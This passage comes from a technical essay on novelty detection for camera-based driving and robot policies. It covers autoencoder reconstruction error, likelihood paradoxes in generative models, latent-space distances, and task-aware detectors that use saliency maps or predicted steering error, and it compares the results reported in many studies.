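5. It averages the results over all pixels.

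As a formula, with *E* for the mean and *Var* for the variance:

*D(x, x̂)* = average over *p* of |*xₚ* − *E*[*x̂ₚ*]| / √*Var*[*x̂ₚ*]

The score divides the error at each pixel by the amount the decoded images typically vary there. An error of 0.1 counts as 5 where they vary by 0.02, but only as 0.5 where they vary by 0.2. This gives less weight to areas that the network always reconstructs imprecisely. Amini and colleagues found the most uncertainty around nearby vehicles, at the distant horizon and in snow beside the road, because the network's 25 variables are too few to encode such details.

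The weighting can reverse a ranking. In the four-pixel example, both copies have an average absolute error of 0.1, so they get the same score if the spread is the same at every pixel. If the spread is instead 0.2 at the two outer pixels and 0.05 at the two inner ones, the brighter copy scores 1.25 and the flattened copy 0.5, the opposite of their order under mean squared error.

There is a statistical argument for some weighting of this kind. *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2020) points out that using mean squared error amounts to assuming the same fixed variance at every pixel. An earlier VAE score that *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes, the reconstruction probability, drops this assumption. For a pixel with predicted mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its negative logarithm is, up to a constant,

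(*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + log *σ*

The first term gives less weight to errors where the model predicts a wide range of values. The second term grows as that range widens, which penalises predicting a wide range everywhere. *D* has no equivalent of the second term, so more spread always lowers the score. This is a problem because an unfamiliar image may make the encoder less certain, which spreads out the 20 decoded images and reduces the weight given to their errors. In Amini and colleagues' results, average uncertainty was about 18 times higher for the images with the worst steering predictions than for those with the best. A monitor that used *D* alone could give such images too low a score.

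Too little spread causes the opposite problem. *Addressing Variance Shrinkage in Variational Autoencoders using Quantile Regression* (Akrami, Aydore and Joshi, 2020) describes how VAEs that learn each pixel's mean and variance together tend to underestimate the variance. Dividing by that variance then inflates the score. Amini and colleagues estimate variance by repeated sampling, but this captures only uncertainty about the code. If the decoder turns every hedge into the same green blur, the 20 copies are nearly identical, so the missing leaves count as large errors.

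### Night frames and camera faults

Amini and colleagues recorded about four hours of driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and used three quarters of it for training. They trained the detector on daytime images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, so about one training frame in twenty exceeds it. The detector flagged 97% of frames recorded at night and 100% of frames from a camera fault that upset the white balance, a common failure of that sensor. They report no false-alarm rate for daytime frames outside the training set.

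The combined network steered slightly worse, with a steering loss on validation data of about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a similar network that only steered. Amini and colleagues put the increase at 14%, although the rounded figures give nearer 16%. Pomerleau had worried that making the middle layer encode irrelevant details might harm the steering, but saw no sign of this in tests. The proposed remedy was to give each task its own middle units, which would also weaken the link between the two errors.

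Distinguishing night images from day images is an easy test. Night images are darker almost everywhere, so the average brightness of a frame would probably be enough to separate most of them. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) uses a small, shallow network to sort day images from night ones, because the two look so different. A white-balance fault also affects the whole picture, by changing its colour. Detecting 97% of night frames is therefore a minimum requirement for a novelty detector, and weak evidence that it would notice an unusual junction in daylight.

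Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, show that a novelty score can do well on an easy test and poorly on a harder one. Their score is related to reconstruction error. A network predicts the features of a partly hidden video clip, and a large prediction error counts as novelty. They trained the network on one driving dataset and used the score to separate clips in that dataset from clips in two others. It reached an AUROC of 0.965, meaning that it had a 96.5% chance of ranking a random clip from the other datasets above a random familiar one. When they used the same network to find clips within the first dataset that were worth a human reviewer's attention, the AUROC fell to 0.533, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The comparison is rough, because the second test had only 83 clips and a clip can be worth reviewing without being novel. But the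 high first figure clearly came from differences between the datasets, such as camera and colour, and not from unusual events on the road.

Another limitation of the Boston test is that Amini and colleagues counted how many night frames the detector flagged but did not measure how badly the network steered in them. Pomerleau's test was small, but it compared the score with actual steering errors.

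Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, ran a test closer to how a monitor would be used. They recorded 180 ten-second robot runs, half of which ended in a failure: a blacked-out camera, a blocked path or an obstacle that suddenly appeared close by. They used the same VAE to score the runs in two ways, by mean squared error and by how far the code's distribution lay from the standard bell curve. The second score detected failures better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the rebuilt images, and in their examples the pixel error responds to harmless fine texture.

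Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, measure novelty in the features of large pretrained image models instead of comparing pixels. They argue that autoencoders trained on limited data lack sufficiently rich features.

In Wang and colleagues' examples, the reconstruction methods also struggled with blocked paths that had few visual features. A plain surface can block the robot and fill its whole view, yet it is presumably one of the easiest things for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

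## Why an autoencoder can reconstruct what it has never seen

Reconstruction error is a useful novelty score only if the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Training does not ensure this, because it lowers the error on the training images but does not limit how well the network rebuilds other images. Plain surfaces are only one kind of unfamiliar input it may rebuild well.

### A proof for linear autoencoders

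Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder rebuilds some inputs perfectly, however far they lie from the training data. A linear autoencoder only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, with no ReLU or other nonlinear steps. Once fully trained, one with *d* units in its middle layer represents the *d* principal components of the data. Let *V* be a matrix whose *d* columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. For data with a mean of zero, the proof runs as follows:

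1. The encoder turns an input *x* into the code *xV*, and the decoder turns the code into *x̂* = *xVVᵀ*. (The weights of a real network may mix the directions, but the decoder undoes whatever mixing the encoder does.)
2. Pick any *d* numbers, call the list *c*, and build the input *a* = *cVᵀ*. This input is a combination of the learned directions.
3. The autoencoder's output for *a* is *aVVᵀ* = *cVᵀVVᵀ*. Since *VᵀV* is the identity matrix, the output is *cVᵀ*, which is *a* itself. The error is zero.
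4. Nothing limits the size of *c*. Starting at the edge of the training data and moving outwards along the learned directions, the distance to every training point grows without limit while the error stays at zero.

If the data have some other mean, the network's constant terms subtract it before encoding and add it back afterwards. Bouman and Heskes show that the argument still holds.

Suppose the training data are the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and the code is a single number. For any new point, the trained autoencoder returns the closest point on the line through the data.

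| Input | Rebuilt version | Mean squared error | Distance to nearest training point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (100,100) | (100,100) | 0 | about 137 |
| (2,3) | (2.5,2.5) | 0.25 | 1 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.1 passes (100,100) and flags (2,3). No other threshold fixes this, because (100,100) has a lower error than (2,3) when it should have a higher one. The error measures distance from the diagonal, but the training points cover only a short segment of it. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error should rise wherever the training data become sparser.

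Pixel values have an upper limit, so no camera image can be as extreme as (100,100). But many possible images within the limits still combine the learned directions in ways no training image does.

### Nonlinear networks and real images

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but those built from ReLU units have much of the same problem as linear ones. Far from the data, the units stop switching on or off, and the network applies a single linear formula, as in the classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied. Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve. They found that the reconstruction error was lower in one area well outside the data than in much of the area the data occupied.

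Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better on a single cluster of points. But with two clusters, the sigmoid network reconstructed points in a band between them more accurately than many of the training points. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train, so switching to them is a poor solution for camera images.

Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They then decoded a grid of possible codes into artificial images and ran each image through the autoencoder. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. (These must be sums over the pixels, since an average could not exceed 1.) A second network, trained on 0 and 1, reconstructed a blend of the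 two digits with an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for its best training image. In both cases, any error threshold that accepts even one training image also accepts the unfamiliar one.

The decoder produced these test images, so they are unusually easy to reconstruct, and a camera is unlikely to record anything like them. They prove that the failure exists but not how common it is. Whether it appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and sometimes the number of training passes. In one low-error area, the decoded images were slanted 1s, which a detector ought to accept. Bouman and Heskes worry mainly that engineers who have only familiar data cannot tell a good network from a bad one. They recommend searching for unfamiliar inputs that the network reconstructs well before relying on it as a detector.

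In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on real handwriting. It separated those digits from the other seven with an AUROC of 0.866, which is far better than guessing on average. The misses were concentrated in particular kinds of image, such as the digit 1, which often had a small reconstruction error.

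### Capacity, clusters and contaminated training data

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained networks on one digit at a time to measure how much a wide code can harm detection. A network trained on 2s separated them from other digits with an AUROC of 0.900 when the code had four numbers. With 798 numbers, about as many as the image has pixels, the AUROC fell to 0.652. For networks trained on 1s, it stayed at 0.998 or above regardless of the code's width.

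A narrow code does not reliably stop an autoencoder from reconstructing novel inputs, since the networks that failed in Bouman and Heskes's work had codes of only two numbers. Yamaç and colleagues even raised the AUROC for 4, 5 and 7 from 0.866 to 0.893 by widening the code from two numbers to nine.

Training data with several clusters cause a different problem. Suppose half the training images have only their left pixel lit, like (0.3, 0), and the other half only their right pixel, like (0, 0.8). A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both kinds perfectly must also rebuild every combination, including (0.3, 0.8), although no training image has both pixels lit. Yamaç and colleagues call this "join blindness" and attribute the small errors on the digit 1 to it. A nonlinear network can avoid it, but ordinary training does not require it to. An autoencoder trained on dry motorways and wet city streets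 might rebuild images of a wet motorway well, even if the driving policy has no experience of stopping on one.

The training data can also contain unusual cases, which the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 0 with 5% 2s mixed in. The 0s dominated early training because they were far more numerous, and their error fell quickly. Once it was small, the large errors on the 2s had more influence on each update. After 10,000 passes, the network rebuilt both digits about equally well. When training was stopped early, the network still rebuilt the 2s poorly, but it had not learned to rebuild the 0s accurately either.

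Nobody inspects every frame of 1,800 hours of driving, so the training data could include a few minutes of a flooded street without anyone knowing. The autoencoder may learn to reconstruct flooded streets from those minutes, while the policy has far too few examples to learn how to respond. The detector would then not flag a flooded street, even though the fallback should take control.

### Unknown digits made of known strokes

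Richter and Roy demonstrated their detector on handwritten digits and letters. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilt letters badly, so the detector flagged them. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) repeated that test and got the same result. With the threshold set at the 99th percentile of the training errors, the detector accepted all 100 digits and flagged all 100 letters.

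The letters came from unusual printed fonts, so they looked very different from handwriting. Rausch and colleagues made the task harder by leaving the digits 2, 3 and 5 out of training and using them as the novel images. The same kind of autoencoder missed 83 of 100, probably because a 3 consists of curved strokes that also occur in 0, 6, 8 and 9, and the network had learned to rebuild strokes. Roads present the same difficulty, because an unfamiliar junction consists of ordinary kerbs, lane lines and asphalt.

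Rausch and colleagues then narrowed the autoencoder's code from 50 units to seven, one for each known digit, and adjusted the other layers. Next, they replaced the pixel comparison with a digit classifier that labelled both the original and rebuilt images, and the detector raised an alarm if the labels differed. Comparing labels might help because a small change in the pixels can be a large change in meaning, as Pomerleau's gap in the lane line shows.

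| Detector | Unknown digits missed (of 100) | False alarms on known digits (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit classifier's confidence, no autoencoder | 14 | 3 |
| Plain autoencoder | 83 | close to 0 |
| Reshaped autoencoder | 8 | 8 |
| Reshaped autoencoder with label comparison | 0 | 20 |

The classifier alone missed 69 of 100 letters, although it looks good in this table. The label comparison missed none of the letters or unknown digits.

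These are large improvements on a toy problem, as Rausch and colleagues acknowledge. They found the best layer sizes by experimenting on this same task, so the 8 misses may understate the miss rate on new data. Zero misses in 100 images is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. They argue that false alarms matter less for safety than misses, but at a rate of 20% per image, a camera delivering ten images a second would produce two false alarms a second. The method also needs a network that outputs classes, whereas a steering network outputs an angle.

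### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar images

An alternative is to score an image by its likelihood. Generative models such as VAEs and normalizing flows learn a probability density over images, which should be high for images like the training data and low for others. The detector raises an alarm when the density is low. A flow computes the density exactly, while a VAE gives only a lower bound.

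Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood can rank images in the wrong order. They trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

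A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise favoured handwritten digits, at 1.833 against 2.958. VAEs and a third type of generative model showed the same behaviour. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a CIFAR-10 flow can drop below 0.1, much worse than guessing.

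Later explanations concentrate on the simplicity of the unfamiliar images. Let *P* be the distribution of familiar images, *Q* that of unfamiliar ones and *p* the model's density. Kim and Yoon start from an equation by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

average of log *p* over *P* − average of log *p* over *Q* = KL(*Q*‖*p*) − KL(*P*‖*p*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

The detector works only if the left side is positive. The KL terms measure how badly the model fits each distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the images are. If the unfamiliar images are much less varied than the familiar ones, H(*Q*) − H(*P*) is a large negative number. It can make the left side negative even if the model fits *P* perfectly and *Q* poorly.

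A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads, so in practice people see those and never see 100 heads.

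Simple images each have a high density, but together they fill almost no volume. Kamkari and colleagues estimate this volume from the number of independent directions in which an image can change while the model still assigns it a high likelihood. Their detector accepts an image only if both this number and the likelihood are high. The detector matched or beat the best earlier results from the same models.

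There are many other repairs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity among them, and criticizes them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Kim and Yoon instead add noise to each image before computing its likelihood. They use a pretrained network's features to compare the image with stored training images, and add more noise the less similar it is. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, which suggests that most of its performance came from the pretrained features.

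Reconstruction error can also be lower for simpler images. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error was nearly nine times smaller on the most strongly blurred images than on sharp ones, because blur removes the fine detail that a VAE reconstructs poorly. Its AUROC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests. An out-of-focus camera would therefore lower such a detector's novelty score for the road.

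### Measuring distance in latent space

The point (100,100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is far from the codes of the training points. Denouden and colleagues use this as a second source of evidence. For an input with code *z*, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

*D* = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes their spread in each direction. With a one-number code, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the code and the mean. In the diagonal example, (100,100) is 98 standard deviations away and (2,3) is only half of one, so the distance detects (100,100), which the reconstruction error misses, but only the error detects (2,3).

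The novelty score is a weighted sum of *D* and the reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation on familiar images so that neither dominates. At the code width where reconstruction error alone worked best, adding *D* raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It rose from 0.861 to 0.912 for networks trained on 3s, but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for networks trained on 5s. Adding *D* also compensated for a code that was somewhat too wide. With 64 numbers in the code, the AUROC for networks trained on 2s rose from 0.696 to 0.937. With 798 numbers, adding *D* made the result worse.

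Beggel and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. They trained a network on pictures of T-shirts and tested whether it could detect pullovers. Average accuracy over the two classes was 0.72 with reconstruction error alone, 0.73 with the likelihood of the code alone, and 0.80 when either measure could raise an alarm.

Bouman and Heskes object that unfamiliar inputs can have codes close to those of familiar ones, so distance or density in latent space may fail as well. For example, suppose half the training points lie around (1,1) and half around (9,9), all on the diagonal. Their mean is (5,5), where the reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance are both zero. Under the combined score, that point counts as the most familiar input possible, although no training data lie near it. Denouden and colleagues avoided this situation by training each network on a single digit,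 but driving data contain many clusters.

A detector could measure the distance to the nearest training code instead of the mean, which would partly answer the objection because it would catch (5,5). If an image's code is very close to that of a training image, and the autoencoder rebuilds both accurately, then the two images must be similar, provided that the decoder turns similar codes into similar images. But Denouden and colleagues considered a nearest-neighbour search impractical for many uses because it must go through the training set for every new image. Two images can also have similar pixels but differ by one distant pedestrian.

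### Newer detectors

Yamaç and colleagues change the training itself. They damage a familiar image *s*, for example by blurring it, to get *s̃*. The network receives *s̃* and produces an output *ŝ*, and training minimises

*d(ŝ, s)* + max(0, *α* · *d(s̃, s)* − *d(ŝ, s̃)*)

where *d* is a measure of distance. The first term pulls the output towards the undamaged image. The second penalises an output that stays too close to the damaged one, and *α* sets how far away it has to be. Ordinary training on undamaged images continues alongside. The network thus gets practice at rebuilding unfamiliar input badly, which ordinary training never provides.

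On five rain tests, this method raised the average AUROC from 0.440 for a plain autoencoder to 0.946, although the training damage did not include rain. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the best version, which also had a wider code and a second autoencoder for the codes, reached 0.929. Unfamiliar objects remain difficult. When the training data were one class of CIFAR-10 photographs and the novel images came from the other nine, the best version averaged only 0.717, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 0.696. The mathematical guarantee covers only inputs near the kinds of damage used in training, so engineers still have to guess in advance what novel inputs might look like.

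Other recent detectors work on learned features instead of pixels. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* computes reconstruction error on the latent codes of a robot's world model. Keser and colleagues fit density models, including a normalizing flow, to pretrained image features. They report that, on driving images, this detects both unfamiliar objects and changes in conditions such as fog better than existing methods do. Likelihood may therefore still work on better features, despite its failures on raw pixels.

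Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, compared eight detectors on 1,850 simulated driving frames, about 15% of which contained an unusual object at a critical point on the road. Most of the detectors used features from pretrained networks. One small model, Tiny-Dinomaly, reconstructs these features instead of pixels. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 and took 19 milliseconds per image on an ordinary Intel processor, which is fast enough for a car's camera. Another detector, SuperSimpleNet, scored between 0.45 and 0.69 depending on the features it used, so pretrained features alone do not ensure good detection.

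The test covered only ten road scenes from one simulator and included no ordinary pixel autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much the features improve on Richter and Roy's method or how well the detectors would work on real roads.

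## Separating novelty that affects driving from novelty that does not

A detector that recognises every unfamiliar image can still stop a robot unnecessarily. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. The detector raises an alarm and the fallback slows or stops the robot, even though the ceiling's colour doesn't affect where the obstacles are and the robot could probably have driven on. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* to argue that detecting unfamiliar images is too pessimistic on its own, because it ignores which parts of an image matter for the task.

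### What makes a change harmful

A change is harmful if it makes the particular policy in use drive worse, even if the correct action stays the same. Nightfall, for example, doesn't change the correct steering, but it was among the most harmful changes in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator.

The amount of novelty in a scene is a poor guide to whether it will affect driving. Mallak and Maalouf found that replacing cars with animals hurt driving only about a third as much as nightfall did, and that some pairs of changes did less harm together than their separate effects would suggest. The harm also depends on the network. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on the same recordings. In unfamiliar conditions, the convolutional network succeeded 40.4% of the time and the transformer 57.2%. An autoencoder trained on those recordings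 would give a frame the same novelty score whichever network was driving. To reflect the difference between the networks, a detector needs some information from the policy.

### Comparing saliency maps instead of images

Valerie Chen, Man-Ki Yoon and Zhong Shao took that information from the steering network in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*. They point out that the shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign should not affect steering, although an ordinary autoencoder has to rebuild both. Their detector works in four steps:

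1. The steering network processes the camera image.
2. A technique called VisualBackProp produces a saliency map, a picture that is brightest where the pixels contributed most to the steering output. It combines the network's deep layers, which respond to relevant features, with its early layers, which locate them precisely.
3. An autoencoder trained on the saliency maps of the training images rebuilds the new map.
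4. The detector compares the map with its rebuilt version and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

The maps depend on the task. They highlighted the edges of the road when the network was trained on real steering angles, but not when it was trained on random ones.

For the comparison in step 4, Chen and colleagues replaced mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small patches, here 11 by 11 pixels. For patches *x* and *y* with means *μ*, variances *σ*² and covariance *σxy*,

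SSIM = (2*μxμy* + *c₁*)(2*σxy* + *c₂*) / ((*μx*² + *μy*² + *c₁*)(*σx*² + *σy*² + *c₂*))

The small constants *c₁* and *c₂* prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 for identical patches and around 0 for unrelated ones. The factors containing *μ* compare brightness, and those containing *σ* compare contrast and pattern. In the earlier four-pixel example, without the constants, the copy that is too bright by 0.1 scores 0.98, while the copy that flattens the ramp into two steps scores 0.67. Like Pomerleau's correlation, SSIM penalises a change in structure much more than a change in brightness.

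The main test used over 45,000 images from real driving in Mountain View, California, as familiar data and images from a model car on an indoor track as novel data. On 500 test images of each kind, SSIM averaged about 0.7 for the saliency maps of familiar images and almost 0 for those of novel images, and the detector flagged every novel image. Richter and Roy's method, the baseline, used mean squared error on the original images and separated the two sets much less clearly. Using saliency maps with mean squared error improved the separation, and adding SSIM improved it further. SSIM also separated clean road images from noisy ones, which mean squared error could not do, although the gap was smaller than between the familiar and novel sets.

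These results show better novelty detection, but not that the detector ignores harmless novelty. A street and an indoor track differ in almost every way, and the test contained no equivalent of the black ceiling. Chen and colleagues state that they do not try to determine whether the steering output is correct, so the network may have handled some of the flagged images well.

A saliency map can also omit whatever the policy wrongly ignores. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 246 recorded scenes with pedestrians nearby and measured how the plans of several driving policies changed. When the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. This is not a collision rate, because the policies planned from recordings and did not control a vehicle. But a saliency map shows what affects a policy's output, so it may leave out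 a pedestrian who hardly affects it.

Wang and colleagues build the detector into the policy. They train the policy to maximise

*I(A; Z)* − *β* · *I(Z; O)*

where *I* measures how much information two quantities share. The code *Z* should contain much information about the action *A* and little else about the observation *O*. The novelty score is the same distance from a bell curve that they computed for the VAE. The better of their two versions detected failures more accurately than the autoencoder and VAE scores on the 180 robot runs. Training on actions mainly improved the location of the problem. In one example, their detector highlighted a closed door, while the VAE highlighted irrelevant texture on the floor. It could also react too early to ordinary chairs and tables, so some needless alarms remained.

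### Predicting the steering error

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, drop the autoencoder and train a second network to predict how wrong the steering will be. It receives the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer. Its target is

*n(x)* = |*y* − *p(x)*|

where *y* is the recorded steering angle and *p(x)* the network's output. A black ceiling that leaves the steering accurate should produce a low score, however strange the image looks.

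Ordinary training images produce few large steering errors for the detector to learn from, so Chen and colleagues create some with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error. In one example, a change too small to notice moved the steering output from a correct 0 degrees to 26 degrees. An autoencoder could not distinguish such images from normal ones because they look almost the same. The new detector's score rose with both the size of the change and the actual steering error. However, the test favoured the detector because it had trained on the same kind of attack. Without this training, it separated attacked images from normal ones less well.

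Increased brightness is a more natural test. As Chen and colleagues brightened the images, the steering error and the new detector's score both grew, while the autoencoder and VAE scores did not reflect the change. Brightness does not alter where the road goes, but it did affect this network's steering. A comparison that is largely insensitive to brightness, such as SSIM, could miss such a problem.

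They also trained each method on one of three driving datasets and tested it on another, for all six combinations. Most methods flagged either every image in the new dataset or none. After training on the Mountain View images, a plain autoencoder missed all the indoor images because they were simpler and had lower reconstruction errors than the training images. Saliency maps did not always help. A VAE that used them flagged only 5% of the indoor images after training on the Comma.ai dataset. The task-aware detector did as well as the other methods, but this test again counted every image from another dataset as novel, whether or not the steering was wrong.

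The error predictor is also a neural network trained on limited data, so on an unfamiliar junction it may predict a small error for no good reason, just as the steering network may choose a bad angle. Measuring performance directly avoids this problem. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a policy with a guaranteed bound on its performance in conditions like those in training. If the policy does worse than the bound allows in a new place, that is evidence of a harmful shift. The method limits both false alarms and misses, and changes that don't affect performance do not trigger it. But it needs a handful of trials, during which the robot must be able to perform badly without causing harm. That could be possible on a test track, but the method can't judge a single frame while the car is moving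 at speed.

### Replacing an unfamiliar scene with familiar ones

McAllister and colleagues keep the collision predictor but change its input. A VAE trained on the same images as the predictor replaces the unfamiliar image with several versions of the scene that look like training images, and the predictor receives those instead. In the building with black ceilings, the VAE should produce images of corridors with white ceilings and the same walls and obstacles.

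A single replacement would be dangerous. If a foreign traffic sign means "stop" but the closest familiar sign means "go", the vehicle would drive on with full confidence. Several replacements might include both signs, and the predictions would then disagree. The procedure is as follows:

1. The encoder turns the unfamiliar image *x\** into a probability distribution over codes of 32 numbers.
2. The program draws a code *z* from this distribution and decodes it into a familiar-looking image *x*.
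3. The collision predictor takes *x* and a sequence of 16 steering actions, *A*, and predicts the time to a collision. If the predictor is an ensemble or uses dropout, its weights *w* also vary from draw to draw.
4. After 100 draws, the program computes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the predicted times.
5. The robot asks a person to take over if *μ* − *β* · *σ* is less than two seconds. A larger *β* makes the robot more cautious.

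The sampling approximates this integral, in which *y* is the collision outcome and *D* the training data:

*p(y | x\*, A)* = ∭ *p(y | x, A, w)* · *p(w | D)* · *p(x | z)* · *p(z | x\*)* d*w* d*x* d*z*

The four factors, from right to left, are the probability of each code given the unfamiliar image, the probability of each familiar image given that code, the probability of each set of weights given the training data, and the probability of a collision given all of these. The integral averages the collision prediction over every combination of code, familiar image and weights, weighting each combination by its probability.

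Suppose four rebuilt images in the building with black ceilings all lead to a predicted collision in five seconds. The standard deviation is zero, so the robot keeps driving even though the original image was strange. Now suppose an odd object ahead becomes a chair in two of the rebuilt images and a patch of floor in the other two, and the predictions are 1, 5, 1 and 5 seconds. The mean is three seconds, which would be acceptable on its own. But the standard deviation is two seconds, and subtracting it with *β* = 1 leaves one second, so the robot asks for help.

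### Results in simulation and on a model car

The first simulated test resembles the ceiling example. The car trained in three environments and was tested in a fourth with the same geometry but different wall and floor textures. McAllister and colleagues plotted the share of crashes avoided against the share of time the car needed help. Adding the VAE step improved the curve for all four collision predictors. A monitor that used only the VAE's negative log-likelihood, a novelty score closely related to reconstruction error, did far worse than any of them.

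In another test, the new environment contained traffic cones, which the car had never encountered. This novelty did affect driving. The VAE step again improved the results, at least when the car drove mostly on its own, and the uncertainty rose when a cone appeared in the image.

The real-world test used 53,018 short motions of a remote-control car recorded in one building and 29,138 recorded in another with different hallways, floors and walls. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted in the second building without and with the VAE step. The columns show the percentage of time the car drove without help.

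| Collision predictor | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single ordinary network | 85.3 → 87.5 | 73.9 → 76.1 | 50.7 → 50.8 |
| Bootstrap | 89.6 → 91.4 | 81.7 → 83.0 | 65.2 → 64.0 |
| Concrete dropout (a form of Monte Carlo dropout) | 82.0 → 88.9 | 74.9 → 79.1 | 56.8 → 56.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop (a probability distribution for each weight) | 83.2 → 89.1 | 76.5 → 79.5 | 56.3 → 56.1 |
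| VAE novelty score alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |

The VAE step helped most when the car handed over control often. At 90% autonomy, which is closer to useful driving, it made almost no difference, and three of the four predictors did slightly worse with it. The choice of predictor mattered more. Even without the VAE step, Bootstrap beat the other three predictors with it at every level of autonomy. McAllister and colleagues give no error margins, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

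The novelty score did worse than chance. It averted 23.6% of crashes, whereas asking for help at random half the time would avert roughly half. Unfamiliar surroundings do not fully explain this, since the score averted only 18.3% of crashes in the training building. A likely reason is that plain walls, which are easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct, fill the camera image just before many crashes and keep the novelty score low.

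Richter and Roy's planner never relied on the novelty score alone, so this comparison puts their approach at a disadvantage. McAllister and colleagues also tried a rule that combined the score with the single network's collision prediction. In the training building, the combined rule did about as well as the network alone. In the new building, at 80% autonomy, adding the novelty score reduced the share of crashes averted from 64.9% to 35.5%.

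All of these figures come from recorded drives and rest on the assumption that a person who takes over always prevents the crash. They measure whether the alarm came at the right time, but not whether the handover would have worked.

### When the encoder leaves out the obstacle

The method assumes, as McAllister and colleagues acknowledge, that familiar and unfamiliar scenes share the same underlying factors, such as the positions of the road and obstacles. The encoder must also recover those factors from images unlike any it was trained on. These assumptions are reasonable for a black ceiling but much less so for a flooded road, where the important factor is the depth of the water, which training on dry roads would not teach a VAE to encode.

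A VAE should replace details that hardly varied in the training data with typical values, which is how a black ceiling becomes white. But if the training data contained no fallen branches, the VAE may also replace a branch with empty road. Every rebuilt image then shows a clear path, every prediction is "no collision", and the spread of the predictions is close to zero, so the robot drives into the branch. Measuring ordinary reconstruction error might at least have revealed the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

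Some evidence suggests that this does not always happen. The cones raised the uncertainty, and in the new building, the example reconstructions changed the floor's colour and shine but kept doors and other objects. However, the simulated training environment already contained other objects, so the VAE could presumably represent an obstacle in roughly the right place. McAllister and colleagues also found that most codes for the new building lay in regions shared with the training images. This helps the decoder produce sensible pictures, but an unknown obstacle could therefore receive the code of an empty corridor.

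VAEs do lose important details in practice. *World Models* (2018) used a VAE to compress images for game-playing programs, but trained it without any signal about which details were useful. The paper reports that the VAE reproduced unimportant brick patterns on side walls in one game but failed to reproduce relevant road tiles in a racing game.

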